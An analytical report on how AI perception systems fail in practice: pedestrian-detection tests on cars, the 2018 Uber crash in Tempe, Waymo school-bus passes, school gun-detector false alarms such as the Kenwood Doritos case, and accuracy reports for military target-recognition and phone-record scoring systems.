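Kidd and Spivey suggest that the Honda and Mazda systems may have treated the strips on black clothing as separate segments instead of one human body, but they say the actual reason is unclear. They say the hardware could also be inadequate, or the detection software too brittle to handle changes in a pedestrian's appearance. For example, glare from the strips could have hidden the rest of the body from the camera, in which case the image was flawed before it reached the classifier.

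All three cars in the study had cameras, and two also had radar, which does not depend on visible light. So at least one of the two cars that did not respond to the strips had radar. Either its radar did not detect the dummy well enough, or the system would not brake on a radar signal unless the camera confirmed it.

Any annotator would label the dummy "person" in all four outfits, so if the classifier was at fault, this is a recognition gap. Unfamiliar input may not be the cause, because the manufacturers' unpublished training data may contain many people in reflective clothing. To find the cause, an investigator would need the classifier's score for each camera frame and a count of similar outfits in the training images. A high score for the dummy would suggest that the braking logic was at fault, while a low score despite many similar training images would be evidence against unfamiliar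 input as the cause.

### Cars that avoided nearly every collision

The Subaru avoided the dummy in 52 of 53 trials, including those with black clothes, low beams and no street lighting, and the Toyota avoided it in all 20 of its trials. Production cars can therefore collect enough information to brake for an adult in any of these outfits. The tests do not show whether these results came from better software or better sensors, so a software update might not bring the other cars to the same level.

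Neither study measured false alarms. Every run had a dummy in the car's path, so a system that braked for any object would have received a perfect score. There is no sign that the Subaru or the Toyota works this way, but the tests cannot rule it out. Runs with a litter bin or a roadside sign in place of the dummy would help show whether a car recognises people or has a very low threshold for braking.

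The good results also cover a narrow range of situations. All the dummies were adult-sized, although image studies suggest that detectors miss children more often. Every test used the same speed and a pedestrian crossing at a right angle. Even in those conditions, 20 successful runs do not rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

### Designing for the dummy

Standard dummies make results comparable between laboratories, but they also let carmakers know exactly what their cars will face. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars, specifies adult and child dummies that follow the international standard ISO 19206-2 in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, a study of person detection for farm robots, reports that the standard requires clothing and visible skin to reflect between 40 and 60 per cent of near-infrared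 light. The study adds that, according to the dummy manufacturer, these properties do not represent the worst case for any type of sensor.

Kidd and Spivey warn that such requirements may encourage a narrow design that works less well on real roads. Even without intending to cheat, a manufacturer could add pictures of the dummy to its training data or adjust its thresholds until the car passes. Either step would raise the test score more than it improved the detection of people, making the score a poorer measure of safety.

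In its earlier night test, which used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, IIHS gave the Forester its top rating, "superior", and rated the CR-V "advanced". In the clothing study, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of trials. The two tests may have differed in more than clothing, so this does not prove that Honda designed its system for the test dummy, but the rating was a poor guide to how the car would handle other outfits.

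*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes Euro NCAP tests in which researchers changed the dummy's clothing, its posture or the surroundings in a standard scenario. Some cars that scored well in the standard scenario braked much less effectively after a minor change, such as traffic cones beside the car's path or a parked car nearby. The published results cover four cars and are only qualitative.

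Palao and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can optimise a system for a narrow set of test conditions. Their results are consistent with this, but a brittle detector could fail in the same way without being tuned to the test. A more direct check would use a second dummy that manufacturers had never seen, dressed like the standard one. If a car braked for the standard dummy but not for the new one, tuning to the standard dummy would be the more likely explanation. This check would also be useful for the Subaru and the Toyota, whose good results also come only from dummies.

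Euro NCAP began to score such variations in 2026, but they count for only about 10 per cent of the marks for avoiding frontal collisions. It assesses changes in a pedestrian's appearance using manufacturers' data instead of track tests. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the assessment is not fully independent, and that a car with limited robustness can still earn a fairly good overall rating. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothing themselves. Choosing the outfits at random shortly before each test would make it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for a particular outfit.

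## Incident records of driverless cars and school gun detectors

Evidence about most machines in ordinary use comes from crash investigations, recalls, police records and lawsuits. These records can prove that a particular failure happened, and they often show how it happened if the machine stored its own data. Calculating a failure rate also requires the exposure, such as the number of miles driven or objects examined. Researchers on a test track know how many times they drove a car towards a dummy, but there is usually no such count for machines in ordinary use.

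IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Most were minor rear-end collisions. Calculating an incident rate from this count also requires the number of miles driven. The cars would have had an incident every 2,700 miles if they had driven 100,000 miles in that time, but every 81,000 miles if they had driven 3 million.

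Incident records are also a biased sample. A false alarm reaches the news when armed police respond to it, but seldom when staff cancel it first. A gun that a detector misses stays unknown unless somebody finds or fires it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and published a timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

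The car used radar, lidar and cameras to detect objects, and labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the car had already detected it, and from a typical goal for its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane.

Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded its tracking history. That left only one position, which was not enough to calculate the object's speed or direction. The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

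| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Along the next lane, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
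| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected the woman early and kept detecting her, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the system changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough for the system to predict her movement, it assumed she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, but she was crossing it.

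At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system classified the pedestrian as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, so that plan no longer worked. The system detected an emergency, but its designers had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began.

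After that second, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Its rules allowed maximum braking only if that could prevent the collision altogether. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact at 39 miles per hour and braked only afterwards.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car could still have stopped in time 2.6 seconds before impact, but not at 1.2 seconds. Its designers had limited how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop at 2.6 seconds, when it was just under 50 metres away, and about 40 metres at 1.2 seconds, when it was about 22 metres away. If the car had predicted her path correctly when it first labelled her a bicycle, it could have stopped without emergency braking.

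The wrong label was therefore part of the cause, but it might not have been fatal in a system that kept the tracking history. Even a correct pedestrian label might not have prevented the death. According to the NTSB, the system was not designed to account for jaywalkers and assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could sometimes predict from a person's observed speed that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them a pedestrian.

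Most annotators would label a woman walking beside a bicycle "pedestrian", so the classifier failed to recognize her. Unfamiliar input is a plausible cause, since people pushing bicycles across dark roads are probably rare in driving data. Checking this would require counting similar people in the training images. Alternatively, the training data may have contained many such people but with inconsistent labels, because some annotators marked the person and others the bicycle.

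After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. It also made Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which it had previously switched off without fully replacing, available while the test system was driving. All three changes reduce the danger from a wrong label, even if the classifier becomes no more accurate.

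The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor supervision of operators and failure to prevent them from becoming complacent about the automation. Uber had relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, so both her distraction and the software's limitations contributed to the crash.

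### Waymo, school buses and pedestrian injuries

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around the front of it. Waymo said the car was leaving a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and that the lights and stop arm were not visible from there.

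By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, some after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo issued a recall in December to correct the software across its fleet.

The car in Atlanta stopped for the bus, so it had evidently detected something in its way. The error must have come later, but it could still have been one of perception. The sensors may never have had a view of the stop arm. If they did, the classifier may have missed the signal, or the planning software may have treated a stop as enough when the law required the car to wait. Engineers could separate these explanations by checking whether the car's log contained an "active school bus" label when it moved off. A single unlucky viewing angle is a poor explanation for the whole problem, because the violations in Austin happened repeatedly.

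Waymo's overall injury record is much better than this suggests. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of its driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The researchers worked for Waymo, although the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

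This comparison accounts for exposure, which a list of incidents does not, and a difference of 92 per cent is too large to dismiss. However, it measures the whole service, including the choice of streets, the speed of the cars and how cautiously they drive around people. A cautious car could injure few pedestrians even if its person detector missed more people than a rival's. The result also applies only to the areas in the study and combines children with adults. It counts illegal passes of a school bus only when somebody is hurt, so the cars could still fail repeatedly in that rare situation.

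### Tesla's system in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a camera-based driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond to it properly. The investigation covered about 2.4 million Teslas and followed four crashes in which the system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In one of the crashes, a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

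Four crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate, which also requires the number of miles driven in glare or fog with the system switched on. Unlike the Tempe crash, they raise the question of whether the camera or the classifier failed, because glare may have hidden the person from the camera, as it may have hidden the dummy in reflective strips. If so, more training pictures would not help.

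A car in that position could still detect poor visibility and slow down or hand over to the driver. This is easier than detecting an unfamiliar object, because software can directly measure differences between a washed-out image and a clear one. If a Tesla continued at speed through such conditions, its handling of poor visibility was at fault, even if its classifier did as well as the image allowed. The driver's failure to intervene would also be a cause.

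### A bag of chips at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches images from existing security cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland bought it in 2023 and runs it on about 9,500 cameras. When the software flags a possible gun, Omnilert's staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it to the district's safety staff, who then cancel or validate the alert. Only a validated alert should lead to a call to the police.

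On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official sequence:

- At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert issued an alert for review.
- At 7:05 and 7:06, two school safety officials and a police department representative reviewed it and cancelled it.
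- At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Officers pointed guns at the students, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation of the alert after the search, but the district, Omnilert and the students' lawsuit place it before the police arrived.

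The principal did not know that anyone had cancelled the alert. According to The Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, she opened the link in the text message, paused the video and enlarged it. The Inspector General noted that someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the second message, which cancelled the alert. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

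The warning also became more definite as people passed it on. It began as a picture of a possible gun. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that the principal's message described the object as something that might not be a weapon. The officers who arrived were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer says the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

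Accounts differ on what the software reacted to. The Inspector General concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand, rather than the bag itself, caused the alert, and described an unidentified item extending slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson attributed the alert to how the bag was lit and other problems with the image. Allen, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025), recalled holding the bag with two hands and one finger out.

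These are all interpretations by people who looked at the picture. An engineer could test what produced the score by editing the image, for instance removing the bag and leaving the hand, and running the same software again. If the score stayed high, the hand would be the more likely cause.

The software was wrong, since an annotator with a clear view would not have labelled the bag a gun. It is less clear whether the input was unlike the training images. Students hold snacks every day, but a crumpled bag at that angle under evening lighting may have been rare in Omnilert's training images. The picture was also ambiguous to people. Omnilert's reviewer forwarded it and the principal acted on it, but the three officials who cancelled the alert recognised that there was no gun.

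The false alarm started the events that led to the armed response, but it had done no harm by 7:06. The armed response happened because someone passed on the alert after it had been cancelled. The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff twice a year and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. Officials told the investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but supplied no attendance records. According to UA.News, the principal had received no training.

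A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same district. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon.

### The finding on racial bias

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias in the software. According to The Baltimore Banner, the investigators reasoned that the software does not factor in race or gender and analyzes only a moving object.

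The absence of skin tone from a gun detector's inputs is weak evidence that its error rates are the same for everyone. Pedestrian detectors do not receive age as an input, yet they miss children more often than adults. In poor light, the outline of an object is harder to separate from dark hands, which could cause either more false alarms or fewer. A single case cannot show whether there is a difference, so an investigator would have to record the apparent skin tone of the person in each of a large number of alerts and compare the results with how often the cameras filmed people of each group.

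Davis also asked whether the principal would have called for help if the students had been white. Testing the software cannot answer that question, because it is about the principal's judgment.

### The lawsuit and the replies

Allen and the three students with him sued on November 17, 2026. The defendants include the school board, the county, the principal, police officers and Omnilert. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that the claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence, and that no court has ruled on them. The students want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

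Omnilert's position has changed somewhat. After the incident, it told CBS News that the system had operated as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. In November 2026, it told WMAR-2 News that the students' ordeal should not have happened, that it was truly sorry, and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The district still uses the software in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

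Omnilert also said its system sends human reviewers anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This argument for a low threshold holds if a false alarm takes up only a few seconds of a reviewer's time, but at Kenwood a false alarm led to police holding four teenagers at gunpoint. A district that cannot reliably stop cancelled alerts from reaching the police should account for that risk when choosing the threshold.

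### What it means that 99 per cent of alerts were false

WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the Inspector General found that more than 99 per cent of the district's alerts were false positives that required no police response. In the Baltimore Banner's slightly different account of the Inspector General's report, staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent of them required alerting the police.

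The share of alerts that were false in the strict sense could be a little lower or higher than the share that needed no police. An alert about a police officer's own pistol would be a correct detection that requires no call to the police. Some false alerts, however, did bring police. According to the lawsuit, as reported in Infobae's *Una IA confundió una bolsa de papas fritas con un arma* (2026), officers had earlier responded to toys, a stapler and a glue gun.

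Label shift alone can produce this figure, so even if it is exactly right, it does not show that the classifier performs worse in schools than in tests.

Take an illustration with invented numbers. A detector examines one million objects, of which one is a real gun. It finds the gun, and it has a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, so it wrongly reports one harmless object in 10,000. The calculation is:

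999,999 × 0.0001 ≈ 100 false alarms

There are then about 101 alerts, of which one is real, so about 99 per cent are false. If the same detector had earlier been tested on 10,000 guns and 10,000 harmless objects, with the same two rates, it would have found every gun and raised about one false alarm, so 99.99 per cent of its alerts would have been correct. The results differ only because guns were far more common in the test.

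The share of alerts that are false is also a poor way to compare detectors when guns are this rare. If the false alarm rate were ten times higher, at 0.1 per cent, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, but the share would rise only from 99 to 99.9 per cent. The number of alerts per camera or per day shows the difference far more clearly.

The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the system in Baltimore County produces 12 false positives a day. If that is correct, each of the 9,500 cameras produces one about every 790 days on average. That rate may be low for a camera that films students all day, but somebody in the district still has to judge a dozen pictures a day, nearly all of something harmless. A person who has cancelled several thousand alerts may find it hard to check the next one as carefully.

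Rarity also affects how to interpret an alert's confidence rating. According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert had a rating of 90 per cent. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of the objects in a detector's training images were guns, and that its 90 per cent rating was well calibrated for those images. The rating then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a gun. In a place where only one object in a million is a gun, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999,999, or about nine in a million. Engineers can correct the score for this if they know how rare guns are in the new place. Without the correction, a principal who reads "90 per cent" may reasonably but wrongly conclude that there is very probably a gun.

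Human review can reduce the share of alerts that are false. If reviewers in the first illustration rejected 95 of the 100 false alarms and kept the real one, five of the remaining six alerts would be false. That would be a large improvement, but most police responses would still be to harmless objects.

Some systems have so many false alarms that the rarity of weapons only partly explains them. Baltimore City's school district, which is separate from Baltimore County's, uses Evolv scanners at school entrances to check people and their bags for weapons. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning in 27 high schools and that about 30 per cent trigger an alert, nearly always for items such as laptops and drink containers. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning. A false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per entry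 would produce one or two.

The scanners detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the report. They may have deterred students from bringing weapons, as a school official suggested, but the record would be the same if students had brought none anyway or if the scanners had missed some. In 2024, Evolv settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had accused it of making deceptive claims about how reliably its scanners detect weapons.

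### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a system made by ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes also has people check each detection before it alerts anyone, and they passed this one on. The company defended the decision, saying the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle.

If so, the posture misled both the detector and the reviewers, because in most pictures it was a good proxy for a rifle. Clarinets may well have been rare in the training data, but the reviewers knew what a clarinet was and still judged the risk too high to ignore. Training on more pictures of musical instruments might prevent the next such alert, but it would not settle how sure a reviewer should be before sending police into a school. That depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm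 of missing a real gun.

ZeroEyes' own account of its results has a related problem. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* quotes the company as saying it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Schools buy the system to find threats, and the total is not a valid measure of that because it does not separate threats from toys. Combining the two makes sense for a detector of gun-shaped objects, since a realistic toy and a pistol can look the same on camera.

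### The Antioch shooting

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria with a pistol. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert gun detector was active at the time but gave no alert for his gun.

Omnilert told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the student had not brandished the gun within view of any camera running gun detection. The company has since advised schools to turn on detection for all suitable cameras. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that a survivor, Antonyous Henin, has sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system.

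If Omnilert's statement is accurate, either the gun was out of sight of every camera or a camera filmed it without the detection software running. The first would be a limit of any system that relies on visible guns, and the second would be a decision about how to install it. In either case, the classifier never received an image of the gun, so the failure doesn't show how it handles unfamiliar input. Recordings from every cafeteria camera, and a list of which cameras had detection switched on, would show which explanation is right.

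A laboratory test on pictures of guns does not measure how often cameras fail to film a gun, because every gun in the test is in the picture. In a hypothetical system, suppose the detector finds 95 per cent of the guns that its cameras film, but the cameras film the gun before the first shot in only 40 per cent of shootings. The system would give an early warning in at most 38 per cent of shootings. There is very little field data to replace these hypothetical numbers. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who has studied gun detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world.

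## Military reports on target recognition

Armed forces rarely release detailed data on target recognition software, which finds military objects or people in sensor data. Investigators of the Tempe crash, by contrast, could reconstruct it second by second from data the car had stored. Most of the public evidence on target recognition comes from officials' remarks, journalism and leaks. A named officer's description of a test is more direct evidence than a figure one newspaper repeats from another, but officers usually leave out the number of images, the threshold and what counted as a correct answer.

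### A missile detector and a steeper view

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor with an oblique view of one surface-to-surface missile, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent.

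A named official gave these figures on the record, so there is little reason to doubt that the program failed badly. The figures are round, however, and the article gives no sample size. It also gives no figure for the original view, saying only that the program performed well when all the conditions were perfect.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which mattered most. A program trained on images of one missile might report only one missile per image. If each new image contained four, it would find 25 per cent of them even if it recognised missiles well from above. There is no evidence that this happened, but testers could rule it out by changing only the angle.

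An annotator would label a missile "missile" from either angle, so the system failed to recognize an object whose correct label had not changed. Simpson said "we fed it the wrong training data", which makes this one of the few military cases in which an official has publicly blamed unfamiliar input.

The program's confidence rating is also a problem. If both figures refer to its reports, an operator who believed the rating would expect one report in ten to be wrong, when three in four were. Engineers could correct the rating only with labelled images from the new view.

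Such images may be hard to get. Cummings, quoted in the article, says that a detector becomes brittle when its training data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. A carmaker can usually send out more cars to photograph pedestrians, but a military may have plenty of overhead images of a foreign missile and almost none from other angles. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial training images from real ones. This can fill in missing angles, but someone still has to test the detector on real images from those angles, which are scarce.

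Later accounts can make the result sound as if it came from combat. In 2026, Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored roughly 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test of an experimental program.

### Project Maven's accuracy figures

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video automatically. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that staff used before the Minab strike. Image detectors are only one part of that platform, which combines many kinds of data, so the accuracy of a Maven detector is not the accuracy of the whole platform.

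The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) repeats them, stating that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate is closer to 60 per cent and drops to 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times gives the same numbers as Maven's accuracy on "objects" overall, and refers to adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility instead of snow. This report uses the narrower wording because tanks are large and have a distinctive shape, so a detector's score on them is weak evidence of how well it finds people or tells a military truck from a civilian one.

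Even the narrower figures don't include false alarms, and "correctly identify" could mean finding a tank in a wide image or naming a vehicle that somebody has already pointed out. York's article gives no figure for soldiers' accuracy in snow. If snow lowered their accuracy too, part of the detector's loss of accuracy would come from harder images rather than from training in the wrong place.

Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson published further figures in her 2026 book *Project Maven*, based on interviews with people who built and used the system. Two reviews, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy* (2026), repeat some of these figures.

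| Place | Reported result | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success rate | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, same models | 30% success rate | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

These results cannot be compared directly. The Somalia figure measures precision, the Ukraine figure counts false alarms by area, and neither review defines "success rate".

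The fall from 70 to 30 per cent is the closest military counterpart to the cross-dataset tests of pedestrian detectors. *Point, click, destroy* links it to the change in background from dusty yellow ground to thick green jungle in the Philippines. A detector that had learned to find dark shapes on pale ground would fail in this way, through shortcut learning. But jungle also hides people, so part of the fall may come from harder images, as with crowded bags at an X-ray scanner. Comparing the detector with one trained in the Philippines, on the same Philippine images, would separate the two causes.

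The count for Ukraine is useful because it includes the area searched. Suppose an area has one real target per square kilometre, and a detector finds 60 per cent of them but also makes ten wrong detections per square kilometre. Only about 6 per cent of its detections would be correct. An analyst deciding where to look first might accept that, but a weapon that attacked every detection would be wrong about 94 per cent of the time. According to *Point, click, destroy*, algorithms developed by Maven now also run inside weapons.

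Algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and trees as people and rocks as buildings in Afghanistan the next year.

The book also describes successes. An analyst once needed 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. These cases show that a detector can find a person whom people overlook, but they don't establish a miss rate, since nobody collected the cases in which the detector detected nothing. A detector that marks many harmless objects will also mark some people whom analysts have missed.

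### Snow, wrecks and camouflage in Ukraine

In an interview for The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Manson says that algorithms accustomed to the deserts of the Middle East and Afghanistan could not recognise tanks in the Ukrainian snow. American staff collected new satellite images of Russian equipment and sent them home for retraining, and the algorithms then became much better at finding tanks.

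This is good evidence of a recognition gap, because the label "tank" stayed the same and new pictures reduced the problem. The interview gives no figure for the improvement, and York's article does not state whether the 30 per cent figure for snow was measured before or after the retraining.

According to *Point, click, destroy*, fixing the problem might take 10,000 accurately labelled images for a single algorithm, and the team reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

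The algorithms also struggled with tanks that had lost their turrets. Missing these wrecks did little harm, because a wreck is no longer a threat, but reporting them as working tanks could lead to an attack that wasted ammunition and endangered anyone nearby. This second error would be a validity gap, since "tank" is still the correct label for a burnt-out tank, and more pictures would help only if annotators labelled wrecks separately.

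Opponents also change their appearance on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. This is a practitioner's estimate given without a count, but he sells semi-autonomous drones and has no obvious reason to understate how well they work. He thinks automatic targeting is more effective in large offensives against targets without camouflage.

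In a sales presentation in October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company said that its algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. In the accompanying video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets. One video cannot establish an error rate, but the company had chosen to show this one.

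### The marines whom a detector missed

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, recounts a test of a person detector. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training the detector on marines who walked around in front of it. They then asked eight marines to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. The marines moved or covered themselves in ways that were absent from its training data.

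Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, so it is an anecdote and not a published experiment. It includes no false alarm rate, no detection threshold and no test with marines who walked normally. It fits the evidence from street images, in which posture and hidden legs affect whether a detector finds a person. The marines were also trying to defeat the detector, which is a harder test than ordinary use.

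The same failure in a machine meant to spare people would endanger anyone it missed. A wounded man dragging himself along the ground, or a family sheltering under a blanket, may look as unfamiliar to a detector as the marines did, even though they are not trying to hide from it.

### Scoring people from phone records

Some military classifiers score people using their phone calls, contacts and movements instead of images. Accounts of two of them, the American SKYNET and the Israeli Lavender, include error rates.

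SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani mobile-phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The evidence is fairly direct because it comes from the agency's own slides, which Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2015. Grothoff and Porup (2016) analysed the slides for Ars Technica in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*.

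The classifier used about 80 properties of each person's phone use, such as travel and calling habits. The NSA knew of only seven couriers to learn from. It trained the classifier on six and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. When the threshold was set so that the classifier missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other people. A later version wrongly flagged 0.008 per cent.

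The records covered about 55 million people, so a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent would produce about 99,000 false reports, and a rate of 0.008 per cent would produce 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 real couriers and the version with the lower false alarm rate found half of them, only about one report in ten would be correct. The miss rate of about half came from a test on seven couriers, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 90 per cent.

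One of SKYNET's highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the slides described as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denied this. His job included travelling to interview militant leaders, so his phone records could easily resemble a courier's. The classifier may have accurately followed the pattern it had learned, in which case this was a validity gap, because the pattern also fits journalists. The slides do not show that anybody was killed because of a SKYNET score, despite the title of the Ars Technica article.

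Yuval Abraham described Lavender in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved the system's use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. About 90 per cent turned out to be affiliated with Hamas. If the other 10 per cent were errors and the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly included. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of a few percentage points.

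A more serious weakness is that the sample tested whether people were affiliated, not whether they were fighters. One source told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". A check that used the same definition would count such workers as correct identifications. The share of legally protected people could therefore have been well above 10 per cent.

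The sources named several groups whom the system sometimes marked wrongly:

- police officers and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants
- relatives of militants
- people with the same name and nickname as a militant
- people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant

The last group shows how war can change the correct label for records that look much as they did before, which is called concept shift. For example, when families flee and pass phones to one another, a phone number can come to belong to a different person.

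The sources also said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male. A check that short would not reveal that the target was a police officer or a man with a militant's old phone.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim, saying they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts have to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the software, its outputs or the checked sample.

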